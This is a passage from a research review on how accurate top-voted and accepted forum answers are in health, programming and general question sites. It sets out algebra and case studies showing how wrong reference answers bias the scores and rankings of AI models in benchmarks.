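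Comparisons within a study are safer. In Farrell's data, the reference works supported 90 percent of the advice about colds and congestion but only 66 percent of the advice about constipation and other bowel problems. They contained no evidence for 36 of the 38 pieces of advice about reflux, wind and vomiting on What to Expect. In the study by Cole and colleagues, 8 of the 10 lowest-rated threads were about chickenpox. This may be partly because American policy recommended vaccinating all children against it, while British policy at the time recommended vaccinating only high-risk groups. Cole and colleagues recruited British assessors, but people from either country could post on Reddit. A reference answer about the vaccine could therefore be correct in one country and wrong in the other.

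Forum answers about rarer conditions may be less accurate because fewer members know enough to correct a mistake. In *Policing of information from internet breast cancer list*, Dhatariya (2006), a consultant endocrinologist, warned that findings about breast cancer, a common and widely discussed disease, might not apply to rarer conditions. He described the evidence for this as anecdotal.

### Credentials and platform design

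If professionals' replies were much more accurate than other users', researchers could reduce errors in their reference answers by keeping only those replies, as the MedRedQA dataset does. The most direct test of this is *You Get What You Pay for* (Ameri, 2020). In the summer of 2014, Ameri collected 100 questions, each with one answer, from each of nine platforms, including Quora, Yahoo Answers and WebMD. Two British physicians, who did not know which site an answer came from, rated each answer's accuracy, completeness, relevance, objectivity, readability and sources. The average rating was 3.33 out of 5. The physicians agreed fairly well on the 90 question-answer pairs they both rated.

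Ameri then looked for features that predicted the ratings using LASSO, a form of regression that drops features that do not improve the prediction. The strongest predictor was expertise, meaning that the platform had certified the person's medical qualifications or research skills. Payment was second, and third was a reputation outside the platform, which people have when they answer under their real names. Voting, virtual points and reputation scores within the platform did not help predict quality. Platforms funded by advertising had worse answers on average, although experts on those platforms still scored above the overall mean.

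These results support filtering by credentials, with some reservations. All the features together explained only 26 percent of the variation in quality. Unpaid experts gave worse answers than paid ones, and the physicians on r/AskDocs are volunteers. Most of the features were properties of whole platforms, and with only nine platforms it is difficult to separate the effect of expertise from other differences between sites that used experts and sites that did not. Ameri compared platforms with and without voting, but did not test whether the top-voted answer in a thread was better than the others.

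In the Italian Facebook groups, Bizzotto and colleagues found misinformation in 21 percent of statements in the group led by experts and 32.4 percent in the group led by fellow patients. The study had only one group of each kind, so the difference could have causes other than who led the group. Moderators were about as accurate as ordinary members, with misinformation in 24.6 percent of their statements compared with 26.2 percent for members. But moderators corrected others more often, and the expert-led group corrected misinformation in more of its threads.

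Cohen, Elhadad and Birk (2013), in *Analysis of Free Online Physician Advice Services*, examined four sites where physicians answered the public's questions for free. They had more than 200,000 answers but did not assess their accuracy. That would have meant recruiting more physicians to review the answers, and they doubted that anyone could show that the reviewers knew better than the physicians who wrote them.

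Their other findings do suggest how physicians' replies might fall short as references. Answers averaged 190 words on the British site NetDoctor and 35 on the Israeli site BeOK, a difference too large to come from Hebrew being more compact. Most short answers dealt only with the patient who had asked. In one, a physician called an ultrasound measurement slightly above the normal range "Totally meaningless." That may have been all the patient needed, but an evaluation that used it as the reference would have no explanation to compare with a model's. On WebMD, one physician's mistaken belief could also have affected many answers, because three volunteers wrote 51 percent of the expert answers there in 2010.

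### What range of error rates the evidence supports

The table leaves out figures that count expressions of sympathy and other comments without advice, except in the last row.

| Kind of flaw | Share affected | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or inappropriate | 6 to 24% of advice; 31% of diagnoses from photographs | Farrell; Knoepke and colleagues; Aboul-Fettouh and colleagues |
| Wrong or unproven, counted together | 31 to 52% of advice | Farrell, recalculated; Høj and colleagues |
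| Incomplete | 23% of assessments of whole threads | Cole and colleagues |
| Potentially harmful | 4% of assessments of whole threads; 5% of posts | Cole and colleagues; *Social Media Content of Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis Groups and Pages on Facebook* |

None of these studies gives a separate figure for outdated advice. They also don't show what share of health questions have no single right answer, because Kanthawala and colleagues chose equal numbers of questions with and without one.

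Many of the samples are small and old. The weight-loss advice dates from 2006, Ameri's answers from 2014 and Farrell's from 2016. Knoepke and colleagues found 24 percent of the advice inappropriate, but the sample had only 82 pieces, so the true rate could be from about 15 to 34 percent. Newer studies can also be small. In *The quality and scope of health information on online drug platforms* (2026), four psychiatrists rated 25 posts from a Polish forum. The average rating was 35.67 on a scale from 13 to 65, slightly below the midpoint.

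The skin study is the closest match for an evaluation that uses the top-voted reply as its answer key, because it tested one highly upvoted comment per question. Its 31 percent figure applies to diagnoses from photographs, mostly by people with no verified qualifications, and may be too high for other kinds of questions. None of these studies measured how often verified physicians on r/AskDocs are wrong, and the best-known ratings of those physicians' replies come from comparisons with chatbots.

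## How accurate programming and general question sites are, and whether votes find the right answers

Programming answers are easier to test than medical ones because anyone can run the code. But code can run correctly and still be insecure, and much of the research on Stack Overflow's accuracy is about security flaws rather than code that doesn't work. Published rates of insecure answers range from about 5 to 45 percent.

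### Security flaws in Java answers

The 45 percent figure comes from Fischer, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* They studied answers containing Java code that uses security libraries, for example to encrypt data or connect safely to a server. Of 1,429 answers, they judged 785 secure and 644 insecure. The insecure share varied greatly by task, with 70 percent (355 of 505) for answers about SSL/TLS, the protocols that protect web connections, but only 6 percent for answers about asymmetric encryption, which uses different keys to encrypt and decrypt data.

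In a typical SSL/TLS case, a program fails to connect because it cannot verify the certificate meant to prove the server's identity. Someone posts an answer with code that accepts every certificate, which removes the error message but lets an attacker pose as the server. The largest group of near-identical insecure snippets had 32 copies of code like this. Only one of the answers warned readers not to use it in a finished product, and for 25, neither the answer nor the comments mentioned the danger.

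The 45 percent figure describes only Java security code that people post repeatedly. Fischer and colleagues filtered more than 40 million posts by topic and by the libraries the code used, which left 25,855 snippets. These were too many to read, so they kept only snippets that closely resembled other code on the site. Readers view such code more often than the rest, but one-off answers could be better or worse.

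The result also depends on the list of faults. A post counted as insecure if it matched any item on the list, and as secure if it used a security library and matched nothing, even if it had a flaw that the list didn't cover. The criteria came from an earlier paper on Android apps by Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017), *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, but the later study applied them more strictly. The earlier paper classed SHA1, an ageing method of fingerprinting data, as secure because attackers could not easily exploit it. The 2019 list treats SHA1 as insecure in digital signatures and login credentials. The earlier paper found 1,161 insecure snippets among 4,019, or about 29 percent. Its more lenient labels probably explain part of the gap between the two studies, though it also had a different sample and used software to label most of the code.

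Some of the insecure answers were reasonable when people wrote them. Four of the 17 insecure posts from 2008 and 2009 used TLS 1.0, which researchers broke only later.

### Why a C++ study found far fewer flaws

Verdi, Sami and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of C++ Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Sourced Code Examples*, reported that 99 of 72,483 snippets were vulnerable. That is 0.14 percent, less than one three-hundredth of the Java rate.

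Much of the difference comes from counting duplicates. The archive they used stores a new copy of an answer's code every time someone edits the answer, so only 2,056 of the 72,483 snippets were distinct, and these came from 1,325 answers. The 99 vulnerable snippets were in 69 of those answers, or about 5 percent.

The remaining gap, between 5 and 45 percent, has several likely causes. The Java study kept only code that uses security libraries, where a single wrong setting can be a vulnerability, while the C++ answers dealt with all kinds of tasks. One C++ answer checks whether a file name ends in ".txt". It works on ordinary names, but an attacker could make a harmful script pass as a text file by hiding a null character, which marks the end of a piece of text, inside the name.

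The C++ answers were also unusually popular. Verdi and colleagues chose answers whose web address appeared in code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their projects. These answers had an average score above 82, which means many people had a chance to notice and correct mistakes.

The reviewers, three graduate students trained in C++ security, had no fixed list of faults like the one in the Java study, and they often disagreed. In a first pass, they flagged 498 snippets as possibly vulnerable. Further review, group discussion and majority votes cut these to 99. Before the discussion, the reviewers' agreement was only 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A stricter panel could have reported a much higher rate from the same snippets.

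Developers don't always agree that a flaw makes code unacceptable. Verdi and colleagues sent 174 reports to GitHub projects that had copied the vulnerable code, and 15 developers replied. None disputed the flaw, but eight kept the code because their program would not be exposed online. Code that is acceptable in a private script can be dangerous on a public server, and people asking on a forum may not mention where the code will run.

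Neither study measured how often an answer fails at its task. The closest figure comes from a study of Java code that Verdi and colleagues cite. About 31 percent of the snippets in that study possibly misused a library in a way that could cause a crash or another failure. These too are potential faults, and the code may have worked for the person who asked.

All these rates can change as users edit old answers and add new ones. Jallow and Bugiel (2025), in *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, repeated six security studies of Stack Overflow on newer data, and four gave significantly different results. Vulnerable snippets now make up a larger share of C and C++ code than one of the original studies had found. One answer from January 2013 still had three weaknesses in December 2018, but by July 2020 someone had fixed two. If an evaluation uses the older copy as its reference, a model's corrected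 code will not match it.

Two results did hold, both about Java cryptography, including the one from the 2017 Android study. Jallow and Bugiel suggest that cryptographic flaws persist because only specialists can find and fix them.

### How many answers are out of date

Zhang and colleagues found that, of the answers commenters flagged as obsolete, 58.4 percent were flagged within a day of being posted. But a new answer probably gets much of its attention in its first hours. An answer that went out of date five years later, when few people were reading it, may never have received a comment. The share of all obsolete answers that were already obsolete when posted could therefore be well below 58.4 percent.

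Comments also flag only a small part of the problem, so they can't show how common obsolescence is. Answers about Node.js, a tool for running JavaScript on servers, had the highest share flagged, at only 0.36 percent. Zhang and colleagues checked more directly by searching for answers that mentioned an RFC, one of the numbered documents that define internet standards. They found 21,591, and half of these (10,793) referred to a document that a newer one had since replaced. Users had updated only 611 of them (5.7 percent), compared with 20.5 percent of the answers that commenters had flagged. Some of the answers that weren't updated may still be correct, because a new standard can leave the relevant rule unchanged.

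In a sample of obsolete answers checked by hand, 63.8 percent still worked on older software. Answers became obsolete mainly because third-party libraries (31.7 percent) or programming languages (30.9 percent) had changed. Dead links and other outdated references accounted for 15.5 percent. A link-only answer is a particularly poor reference, because once the linked page disappears, nothing is left to compare with a model's reply.

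### How accurate general answers are

Fan and colleagues judged that 94.5 percent of the ELI5 answers they sampled fully addressed the question, and that 90.2 percent did so with an explanation. They did the judging themselves and did not ask specialists to check the facts, so an expert could find further errors among the answers that passed.

Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) did use experts in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Long-form Question Answering*. They took 698 newer questions from the same subreddit, posted between November 2022 and March 2023, and the top-voted answer to each. For each of seven fields, from physics to law, three people with a degree in the subject highlighted mistakes in the text and explained what was wrong.

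For each answer, the score for factual accuracy was

1 − (sentences with a factual error ÷ all sentences).

The experts scored relevance and completeness the same way. The forum answers did well on accuracy and relevance but poorly on completeness, and their examples and links were often unhelpful. The scores are averages over sentences, so they can't give a reference error rate. An average of 0.9 could mean that one answer in ten was entirely wrong, or that every answer had one bad sentence in ten.

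Many of the marks for incompleteness are debatable. When someone asked how copyright differs from trademark, the top-voted answer said that a trademark would protect the band AC/DC's logo, while copyright would protect its music and lyrics. An expert objected that copyright also covers other creative works, but the answer had also said that copyright would cover an album cover. Another answer correctly stated that electric heaters turn all the power they use into heat, and an expert marked it as incomplete because it didn't explain the mechanism.

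Most answers had only one expert reader. On a subset of about 15 percent, Sachdeva and colleagues measured how much the experts agreed on whether the Reddit reply or an AI answer was better overall. Agreement averaged 0.36 on a scale like the one above, ranging from 0.01 in physics to 0.59 in law. They do not report agreement about individual errors, which could have been higher.

The experts also found false assumptions in about 40 percent of the questions about technology and economics. An answer that accepts such an assumption may mislead the reader even if it is relevant and complete.

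Questions about English offer another test, because any fluent speaker can judge many of the answers. *ELQA* (Behzad, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) collected more than 70,000 questions from two Stack Exchange sites, one for language enthusiasts and one for learners. Two of the researchers read 250 question-answer pairs from a part of the dataset that excluded questions with no well-rated answer, and found 91.8 percent of the answers acceptable. The rate for the sites as a whole could be lower because of that filter. The result is close to the ELI5 figure and has the same weakness, since the people who built the dataset also judged it.

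### What has changed since ChatGPT

Most of these audits used answers from before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Both the questions and the people answering them have changed since then.

*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) found that basic questions fell from about 33 percent of Stack Overflow questions before generative AI to 6.7 percent three years later. People presumably now take simple problems to a chatbot. If harder questions attract more wrong answers, the older audits could understate the error rate in a dataset built from recent posts.

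Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, followed Stack Overflow users for a year before and a year after the release. They separated users who had mostly asked questions from those who had mostly answered them. After the release, the habitual askers posted fewer questions and more answers. Their answers became more similar to those OpenAI's GPT-3.5 gave to the same questions, and a smaller share of them were accepted. The habitual answerers wrote less, but a larger share of their answers were accepted.

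This suggests that some members were posting chatbot answers, or using a chatbot to edit their own, and that askers found these answers less useful. Kim and colleagues measured whether askers accepted an answer, not whether it was correct, so this is not direct evidence of lower accuracy. An answer can also resemble a chatbot's without a chatbot having written it. The data end in November 2023.

Moderators have removed some suspected AI answers, but not enough to clean up the archive. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) compared copies of the Stack Exchange archive from September 2023 and April 2024. Of 3.55 million answers, only 4,663 had disappeared, and 1,867 of those dated from after ChatGPT's release. On sites with a lot of code, the deleted answers from that period contained words typical of language models at nearly twice the rate of those that remained,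 so moderators seem to have removed the right kind of answer. The comparison doesn't include answers they deleted before September 2023.

None of the three studies checked whether the newer answers were correct. A researcher building a test now can be less certain of the error rate of recent forum answers than of older ones.

### What votes and acceptance measure

If the community's own signals picked out correct answers, a researcher could use only the replies the community rated best, even on a site with a high error rate. The Java study tests this idea directly for security.

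| | Secure answers | Insecure answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5 | 14 |
| Share marked as accepted | 38% | 37% |
| Average reputation of the author | 18,654 | 14,678 |
| Average views of the thread | 18,713 | 36,580 |

Votes gave almost no information about whether an answer was secure. Insecure answers had a higher average score, but the difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.97). The test compares the order of the scores rather than their averages, so a few insecure answers with very high scores probably account for the higher average.

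Acceptance was no better an indicator of security. Of the 536 accepted answers, 239 (45 percent) were insecure, and the rate among unaccepted answers was also 45 percent.

Reputation was a slightly better guide to secure answers than Fischer and colleagues acknowledge. Stack Overflow members earn points when others vote for their posts, and those with at least 20,000 points are "trusted users". In the paper's abstract and results section, 34 percent of trusted users' answers were insecure (71 of 208), but the introduction gives 36 percent (26 of 72) without explanation. If the larger count is right, trusted users were noticeably more reliable than everyone else, whose answers were insecure 47 percent of the time. With the smaller count, the gap could be due to chance. Either way, about a third of trusted users' answers were insecure. Members earn points for answers on any subject, so a trusted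 user may be an expert on Android screens who knows little about encryption.

Askers seem to accept answers based on whether their immediate problem went away. They accepted 13 of the 32 answers in the largest insecure group, where the code made an error message disappear, but only 18 of the 65 in the largest secure group. Those secure answers offered standard code for logging in to Facebook from an Android app, and most did not solve the asker's particular problem.

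An answer can also stay marked as accepted long after it stops being the best one. One person asked in 2011 for a simple way to encrypt text in Java and accepted an answer that used DES, an insecure method. Commenters pointed out the weakness, and someone posted a secure alternative in 2013. Zhang and colleagues found that 44.1 percent of the obsolete answers they studied were accepted, and they found no case in which the asker had moved the mark to a newer answer.

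Votes depend on where and when people see an answer as well as on its quality. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) reports an experiment in which moving an answer up one position could almost double its chance of being chosen. The paper concludes that position, rather than quality, is a major reason for an answer's popularity. Early votes can therefore help an answer get more votes later on any site that lists the highest-scoring answers first.

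*The Myopia of Crowds* (2016) analysed five years of activity on 250 Stack Exchange sites and found that users relied on simple rules of thumb, especially when a question had many answers. Voters tended to favour older answers before the asker had accepted one, and newer answers afterwards. Askers relied on rules of thumb more than voters did, perhaps because voters need some reputation on the site and so tend to have more experience. This is a reason to trust votes more than the asker's choice when the two disagree.

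Votes gave some indication of correctness in the English-language data. Behzad and colleagues asked six native speakers to rate answers to 75 questions without knowing the answers' sources. The answers that site users had rated highest averaged 4.49 out of 5 for correctness and completeness, compared with 3.91 for those users had rated lowest. The gap was 0.83 points on the learners' site and 0.42 on the enthusiasts' site, where the low-rated answers were better than those on the learners' site. One learner asked why the proverb "All that glitters is not gold" has "is" rather than "are". The top-rated answer explained that "glitters" is a verb and that the subject, "all", can be singular. The low-rated answer called "all" a "third person single group", which would be of little help to a learner.

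The same ratings show how a confident style could mislead forum members, who have only one vote to judge both form and content. The raters also scored how well-formed each answer looked, ignoring whether it was right. Answers by a 2022 version of GPT-3 averaged 4.84 for form, as high as the best human answers, but 3.70 for correctness and completeness, below the low-rated human ones. Behzad and colleagues noticed that raters sometimes preferred the model's authoritative, teacher-like tone.

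Votes are probably most reliable when ordinary readers can check the answer, as fluent speakers can with a question about English usage. Most voters never see a flaw that appears only during an attack or after a software update. A researcher who keeps only top-voted or accepted answers will therefore get replies that people found useful, but will remove few of these hidden errors.

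## What a wrong reference does to a model's score

Some top-voted and accepted answers are wrong, so using them as an answer key can make a model's score inaccurate. For questions with one right answer, simple algebra gives the exact effect, which depends on how many references are wrong and how the model answers those questions.

### The bias formula

Let *e* be the reference error rate. Three more quantities describe the model:

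- *r* is its accuracy on questions where the reference is right.
- *s* is its accuracy on questions where the reference is wrong.
- *c* is how often it repeats the reference's error on the questions where the reference is wrong.

A model cannot give both the right answer and the wrong reference answer to the same question, so *s* and *c* add up to at most 1. They add up to less if the model sometimes gives a different wrong answer.

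The references are right for a share 1 − *e* of the questions and wrong for a share *e*, so

true accuracy = (1 − *e*)*r* + *es*.

The measured score counts agreement with the reference. Where the reference is right, agreeing with it is the same as being right. Where it is wrong, the model can agree only by repeating the error, so

measured score = (1 − *e*)*r* + *ec*.

Subtracting true accuracy from the measured score gives

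bias = *e*(*c* − *s*).

The bias is negative if the model gives the right answer more often than it repeats the error, and positive if the reverse is true. Its size never exceeds *e*. The measured score does not include *s*, so a model that correctly answered every question with a wrong reference would get the same score as one that left all those questions blank.

The algebra assumes a grader that always recognises whether two answers agree, which real AI judges do not.

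### Two models with the same answer key

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and 20 percent of the references are wrong. Models X and Y are both 95 percent accurate where the reference is right. Where the reference is wrong, X usually gives the right answer (*s* = 0.8, *c* = 0.05) and Y usually repeats the error (*s* = 0.2, *c* = 0.7).

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct where the reference is right (of 800) | 760 | 760 |
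| Correct where the reference is wrong (of 200) | 160 | 40 |
| Repeats the wrong reference (of 200) | 10 | 140 |
| True accuracy | 92% | 80% |
| Measured score | 77% | 90% |
| Bias | −15 points | +10 points |

Model X is 12 points better than model Y but scores 13 points lower. Y may have learned much of its information from the forum that supplied the references, and X from textbooks.

### The score ceiling

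A perfect model has *r* = 1, *s* = 1 and *c* = 0, so it scores 1 − *e*, which is 80 percent in the example. A model can score higher than that only by repeating some of the references' errors, so Y's score of 90 percent is a warning sign.

Scores above the ceiling do occur. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, audited a standard test in which a program sorts scanned pages into 16 categories, such as letters, memos and invoices. The 400,000 pages come from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, not from a forum. About 10.5 percent of the labels are wrong. If the rate is the same in the part used for testing, a perfect classifier would score 89.5 percent, but the best published score is 98.8. A classifier with that score must repeat the wrong label on at least 9.3 percent of all pages, or nearly nine out of ten of the mislabeled ones, so its true accuracy is at most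 about 91 percent.

Classifiers probably learn these errors from the training pages, which come from the same collection. Larson and Leach found duplicates or near-duplicates of 35.2 percent of the test pages among the training pages, so a classifier can sometimes score a point by remembering a label. A language model is in much the same position when it has read a forum's old threads and is then tested on similar ones from that forum.

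Strictly speaking, a model can be correct more often than the references it is scored against, although Larson and Leach write that it cannot. Model X is right on 92 percent of the questions and the references on only 80 percent, but the model's score doesn't reflect this.

Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) gave an early warning about the ceiling in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*. They paid crowd workers to judge answers from MS MARCO, another non-forum dataset, in which a system answers a question using up to ten paragraphs of text. The workers found only 73.5 percent of the reference answers correct, 2 points more than for the best system of the time.

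When Chaganty and colleagues examined 30 of the rejected references, they found that about 95 percent were wrong and that the paragraphs contained an answer to 62 percent of the questions. They put the real limit for a system at about 90 percent. Scored against the existing references, the system could easily have seemed close to human level with little left to gain, and a perfect system would have lost credit for most of the improvement that was still possible.

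One MS MARCO question asked when in pregnancy a woman can feel the fetus move. The reference answer was "37 to 41 weeks", which is when most babies are born. Two versions of one system gave the same wrong answer and received a perfect score for overlap with the reference. Of 1,455 different answers, only 19 were wrong but scored above 0.5 out of 1, while 815 were right but scored below 0.5. Many of these low scores probably weren't caused by wrong references, since the measure also penalises correct answers that use different words from the reference.

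For a forum, the ceiling on a model's score depends on the task. *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026) asked people to choose the best answer to Stack Overflow questions from the text alone, and they chose the answer marked as best on the site 66 percent of the time. A model that always agreed with them would therefore score 66 percent on a test of picking the site's best answer. The site's other choices were not necessarily wrong, because a question can have several correct answers. If 6 to 24 percent of top-voted health replies were wrong, in line with most of the studies of forum advice, a perfect model would score between 76 and 94 percent against them.

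### When errors cancel and when they reverse the order

The measured gap between two models is the true gap plus the difference between their biases. If the models have the same value of *c* − *s*, their biases are equal and the measured gap is correct, even though both scores are wrong. For example, a third model, Z, behaves like X where the reference is wrong but is only 90 percent accurate where the reference is right. Z's true accuracy is 88 percent and its measured score is 73 percent, so it is 4 points behind X in both.

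Reference errors can also shrink the gap between models without changing their order. If the reference errors are independent of the models' errors, a model is as accurate where the reference is wrong as where it is right, so *s* = *r*. On a yes-or-no question with a wrong reference, a model that is wrong must repeat the reference's error, which gives Dorner and Hardt's result that the gap shrinks to 1 − 2*e* of its true size. On an open question, two independent mistakes will rarely match, so *c* is close to 0 and the gap shrinks only to 1 − *e* of its true size. With 20 percent of the references wrong, a true gap of 5 points would then shrink to about 4.

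The order reverses when the weaker model's bias exceeds the stronger model's bias by more than the true gap. In the example, the biases differ by 25 points and the true gap is 12. Since each bias lies between −*e* and +*e*, two biases can differ by at most 2*e*, so a true lead larger than that cannot be reversed. If 5 percent of the references are wrong, the stronger model will still rank first if its true lead is more than 10 points. But when the top models are less than a point apart, an error rate of 1 percent could change which one comes first.

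Researchers can accidentally raise the share of wrong references when they try to make a test harder. X disagrees with the reference on 230 of the 1,000 questions. The reference is right on 40 of these and wrong on the other 190. If researchers kept only the 230 questions that X "failed", 83 percent of the references in the new test would be wrong.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that image benchmarks built from items that models fail collect wrong labels. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) compared ImageNet with benchmarks derived from it. Among images to which two dissimilar models gave the same label, wrong labels were 1.7 to 5.8 times as common in the derived benchmarks as in ImageNet. A forum test could have the same problem. If a researcher built a "hard" test from the patient questions on which all five models in Munnangi and Savage's test lost marks, it could have an unusually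 high share of poor references.

### What models did when 211 labels were wrong

Calculating *s* and *c* requires corrected references as well as the models' answers. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to calculate both for a task in which a system picks the meaning of a word in a sentence from a dictionary's list. The labels do not come from a forum, but the questions are meant to have one right answer, as the formula requires.

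Three lexicographers independently reviewed 363 items on which AI models' answers conflicted with the existing label. They didn't know which meaning was the existing label or which one the models had given. If at least two chose the same meaning, it became the new label. One item was the word "week" in a sentence about talks held over "the past week". The old label meant seven days starting on a Sunday, but all three reviewers chose the meaning that covers any seven days in a row. The review changed 211 labels in a test of 4,861 items, so *e* is at least 4.3 percent.

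| System | *s* | *c* | Bias (points) | Score with old labels | Score with new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.02 | −3.8 | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.84 | 0.08 | −3.3 | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| ConSeC | 0.54 | 0.37 | −0.7 | 84.2% | 84.9% |
| BEM | 0.45 | 0.37 | −0.3 | 79.3% | 79.7% |

ConSeC and BEM, older systems built for this task, repeated the wrong label on more than a third of the 211 items, while GPT-5.5 did so on 5. The old labels therefore understated GPT-5.5's accuracy by almost 4 points and ConSeC's by less than one point.

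Two corrections to the labels changed which system ranked first. On the original 2017 labels, a specialised system called SANDWiCH ranked first of 11 with 86.6 percent, and GPT-5.5 scored 85.4 percent. After a correction published in 2022 and the new one, GPT-5.5 ranked first with 95.6 percent and SANDWiCH ranked sixth with 85.2 percent.

The 211 corrections also reversed the order of three of the best systems. On the 2022 labels, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was just ahead of Claude Fable 5, which was just ahead of GPT-5.5. But after adjusting for the number of comparisons, Philippov and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any two of them, so a buyer can't use either order to tell which model is better.

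The method for selecting items favours GPT-5.5. Reviewers saw a label only if at least six of eight versions of GPT-5.5 disagreed with it. If GPT-5.5 shared an error with the old labels, the error is probably still in the answer key and still earns GPT-5.5 a point. This can't explain the whole difference between new and old systems. Gemini, which wasn't used in the selection, gained 2.8 points from the corrections, and Claude Fable 5, which came out afterwards, gained 3.3.

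Philippov and colleagues also tested where the older systems' errors came from. They used a frontier model to relabel the training text of three of these systems, then retrained them without changing anything else. Accuracy rose by several points on tests that had not been relabelled, so some of the systems' mistakes had evidently come from wrong labels in their training data. A language model trained on forum threads may be less affected, because its training data will also include sources that contradict the forum.

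### Finding wrong references from models' answers

Reviewing every reference takes a lot of work, so researchers look for ways to find the suspicious ones. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel collected answers from 114 models to 20,986 questions. The questions came from seven benchmarks covering maths, science and comparing AI answers. None of the benchmarks took its answer key from a forum.

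Their method rests on the idea that stronger models should agree with a correct reference more often than weaker ones. If agreement falls as ability rises, the reference may be wrong. They model the chance that a model agrees with the reference as

*g* + (*d* − *g*) × σ(*a*(θ − *b*)),

where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 as ability increases. The chance of agreement therefore starts near *g* for very weak models and approaches *d* for very strong ones.

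Land and Bikel fit this curve to each question twice, first assuming that an extremely strong model would always agree with the reference (*d* = 1), then assuming that it never would (*d* = 0). They then rank the questions by how much better the second fit explains the answers. Among the 200 most suspicious questions, 95 percent of those with a clear answer had a wrong reference. One of these references was the claim that women are expected to take the lead in business meetings in Japan.

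The 95 percent figure comes from GPT-5.4, which weighed the verdicts of several strong models, so both the method and the check would miss an error that all strong models share. If a misconception is so common on a forum that most models have learned it, strong models would agree with the wrong reference and the question would not be flagged. Such errors raise scores, so removing the flagged questions could leave the most misleading references in place. The method can also flag a correct reference if strong models all give the same plausible wrong answer. Land and Bikel therefore treat the ranking as a list of questions to review.

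The audit also shows how much a high *c* could raise a model's score. On the wrong labels it detected, *c* was 0.78 for Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, the reward model that stood out from its peers, and 0.38 for similar models. When a question has only two options, a model that does not repeat the error must be right, so *s* = 1 − *c*. *c* − *s* is therefore 0.56 for Skywork and −0.24 for the others. The audit flagged about 5 percent of the questions it analysed. At that error rate, Skywork would gain 2.8 points and each of the others would lose 1.2, a difference of 4 points. In one difficult set of chat questions, the audit flagged 32 percent. If all of those references were wrong, the difference would be about 26 points.

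### When models overtake the people who wrote the references

As models improve, *s* rises, but the stored references stay the same. If a model rarely repeats the errors in those references, its bias therefore moves towards −*e*, and the wrong references make its score understate more of its progress.

Machine translation seems to have reached this stage. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, examined results from WMT, an annual competition in which annotators mark errors in both the human reference translations and the systems' output. In 2022 and 2023, the human reference came first in five of the six language pairs they examined. In 2024 it came first in none of the three they examined, ranking from second to ninth. Annotators marked at least one error in 19 to 87 percent of the reference segments (short stretches of text), depending on the language pair and year.

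These percentages are not values of *e*, because a segment counts even if its only fault is awkward style, and a sentence has many acceptable translations. But the same effect appears in the 2024 English-to-German data, which has two human translations of each segment. Kim and colleagues took 288 segments in which one translation had no marked errors and scored it against the other. On a measure that counts shared character sequences, it averaged 59.9 when the other translation also had no marked errors and 52.2 when the other had some. Some of the drop probably came from harder segments, since a measure that uses no reference also scored the second group lower.

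They then deliberately damaged references in seven ways and re-ranked nine translation systems. For five kinds of damage, such as typing errors or an added sentence, at most 2 of the 36 pairs of systems changed order. Swapping names for other names changed the order of as many as 8 pairs.

When GPT-5.5 swapped the names in the references, scores on the character-sequence measure rose by an average of 43 points. Replacing a few names should not make a reference that much more similar to a system's translation, so GPT-5.5 probably changed other wording as well. The experiment shows that some changes to the references can change how systems rank, but it is weak evidence that wrong names alone would do so.

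### Stable rankings

Random errors in the reference answers usually don't change how models rank. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how 37 models respond to harmful requests and to culturally sensitive situations in ten countries. Language models generated the 5,500 test cases and native speakers reviewed them, so the test does not use forum answers. An AI judge decides whether each response is safe, and it agreed with human annotators on 82.9 percent of 700 responses to harmful requests.

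To test whether the judge's mistakes could have changed the findings, Choi and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations that randomly flipped its verdicts, using the observed rates of disagreement. The rankings changed little, with an average correlation with the original ranking (where 1 means an identical order) of between 0.933 and 0.975, depending on the assumed error rates.

The models were also very far apart. Harmful requests succeeded 2.8 percent of the time with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 98.8 percent with Mistral Large 3, and no plausible number of random flips would reverse that order. Choi and colleagues add that their simulations "do not rule out systematic bias". A random flip is equally likely to affect any model's answers, so the simulations cannot reproduce a case like X and Y, where only one model shares the errors.

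Systems may rank in the same order on two sets of questions because both sets contain the same kinds of errors, so a matching order doesn't prove that the ranking is right either. *SALUS* (2026) examined BIRD, a benchmark in which systems turn English questions into database queries, with a public development set and a hidden test set. Some systems scored too close together on the development set to separate statistically, yet they kept the same order on the hidden set far more often than chance would predict. The paper suggests that the two sets share annotation errors that reward the same systems. This is possible, but small real differences in ability would also produce some of this agreement.

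### Using the formula on forum data

Maths forums come closest to meeting the formula's assumptions, because a maths problem often has one right answer. *Leveraging Online Olympiad-Level Math Problems for LLMs Training and Contamination-Resistant Evaluation* (2025) started with about 1.08 million discussions from Art of Problem Solving, a competition maths site. It kept the 478,337 that began with a maths question, extracted solutions from the replies, and tested models on the newest discussions. As with Xu and colleagues' fresh ELI5 questions, using new discussions should lower *c* when the error is a careless slip in a single reply, but not when it is a common misconception.

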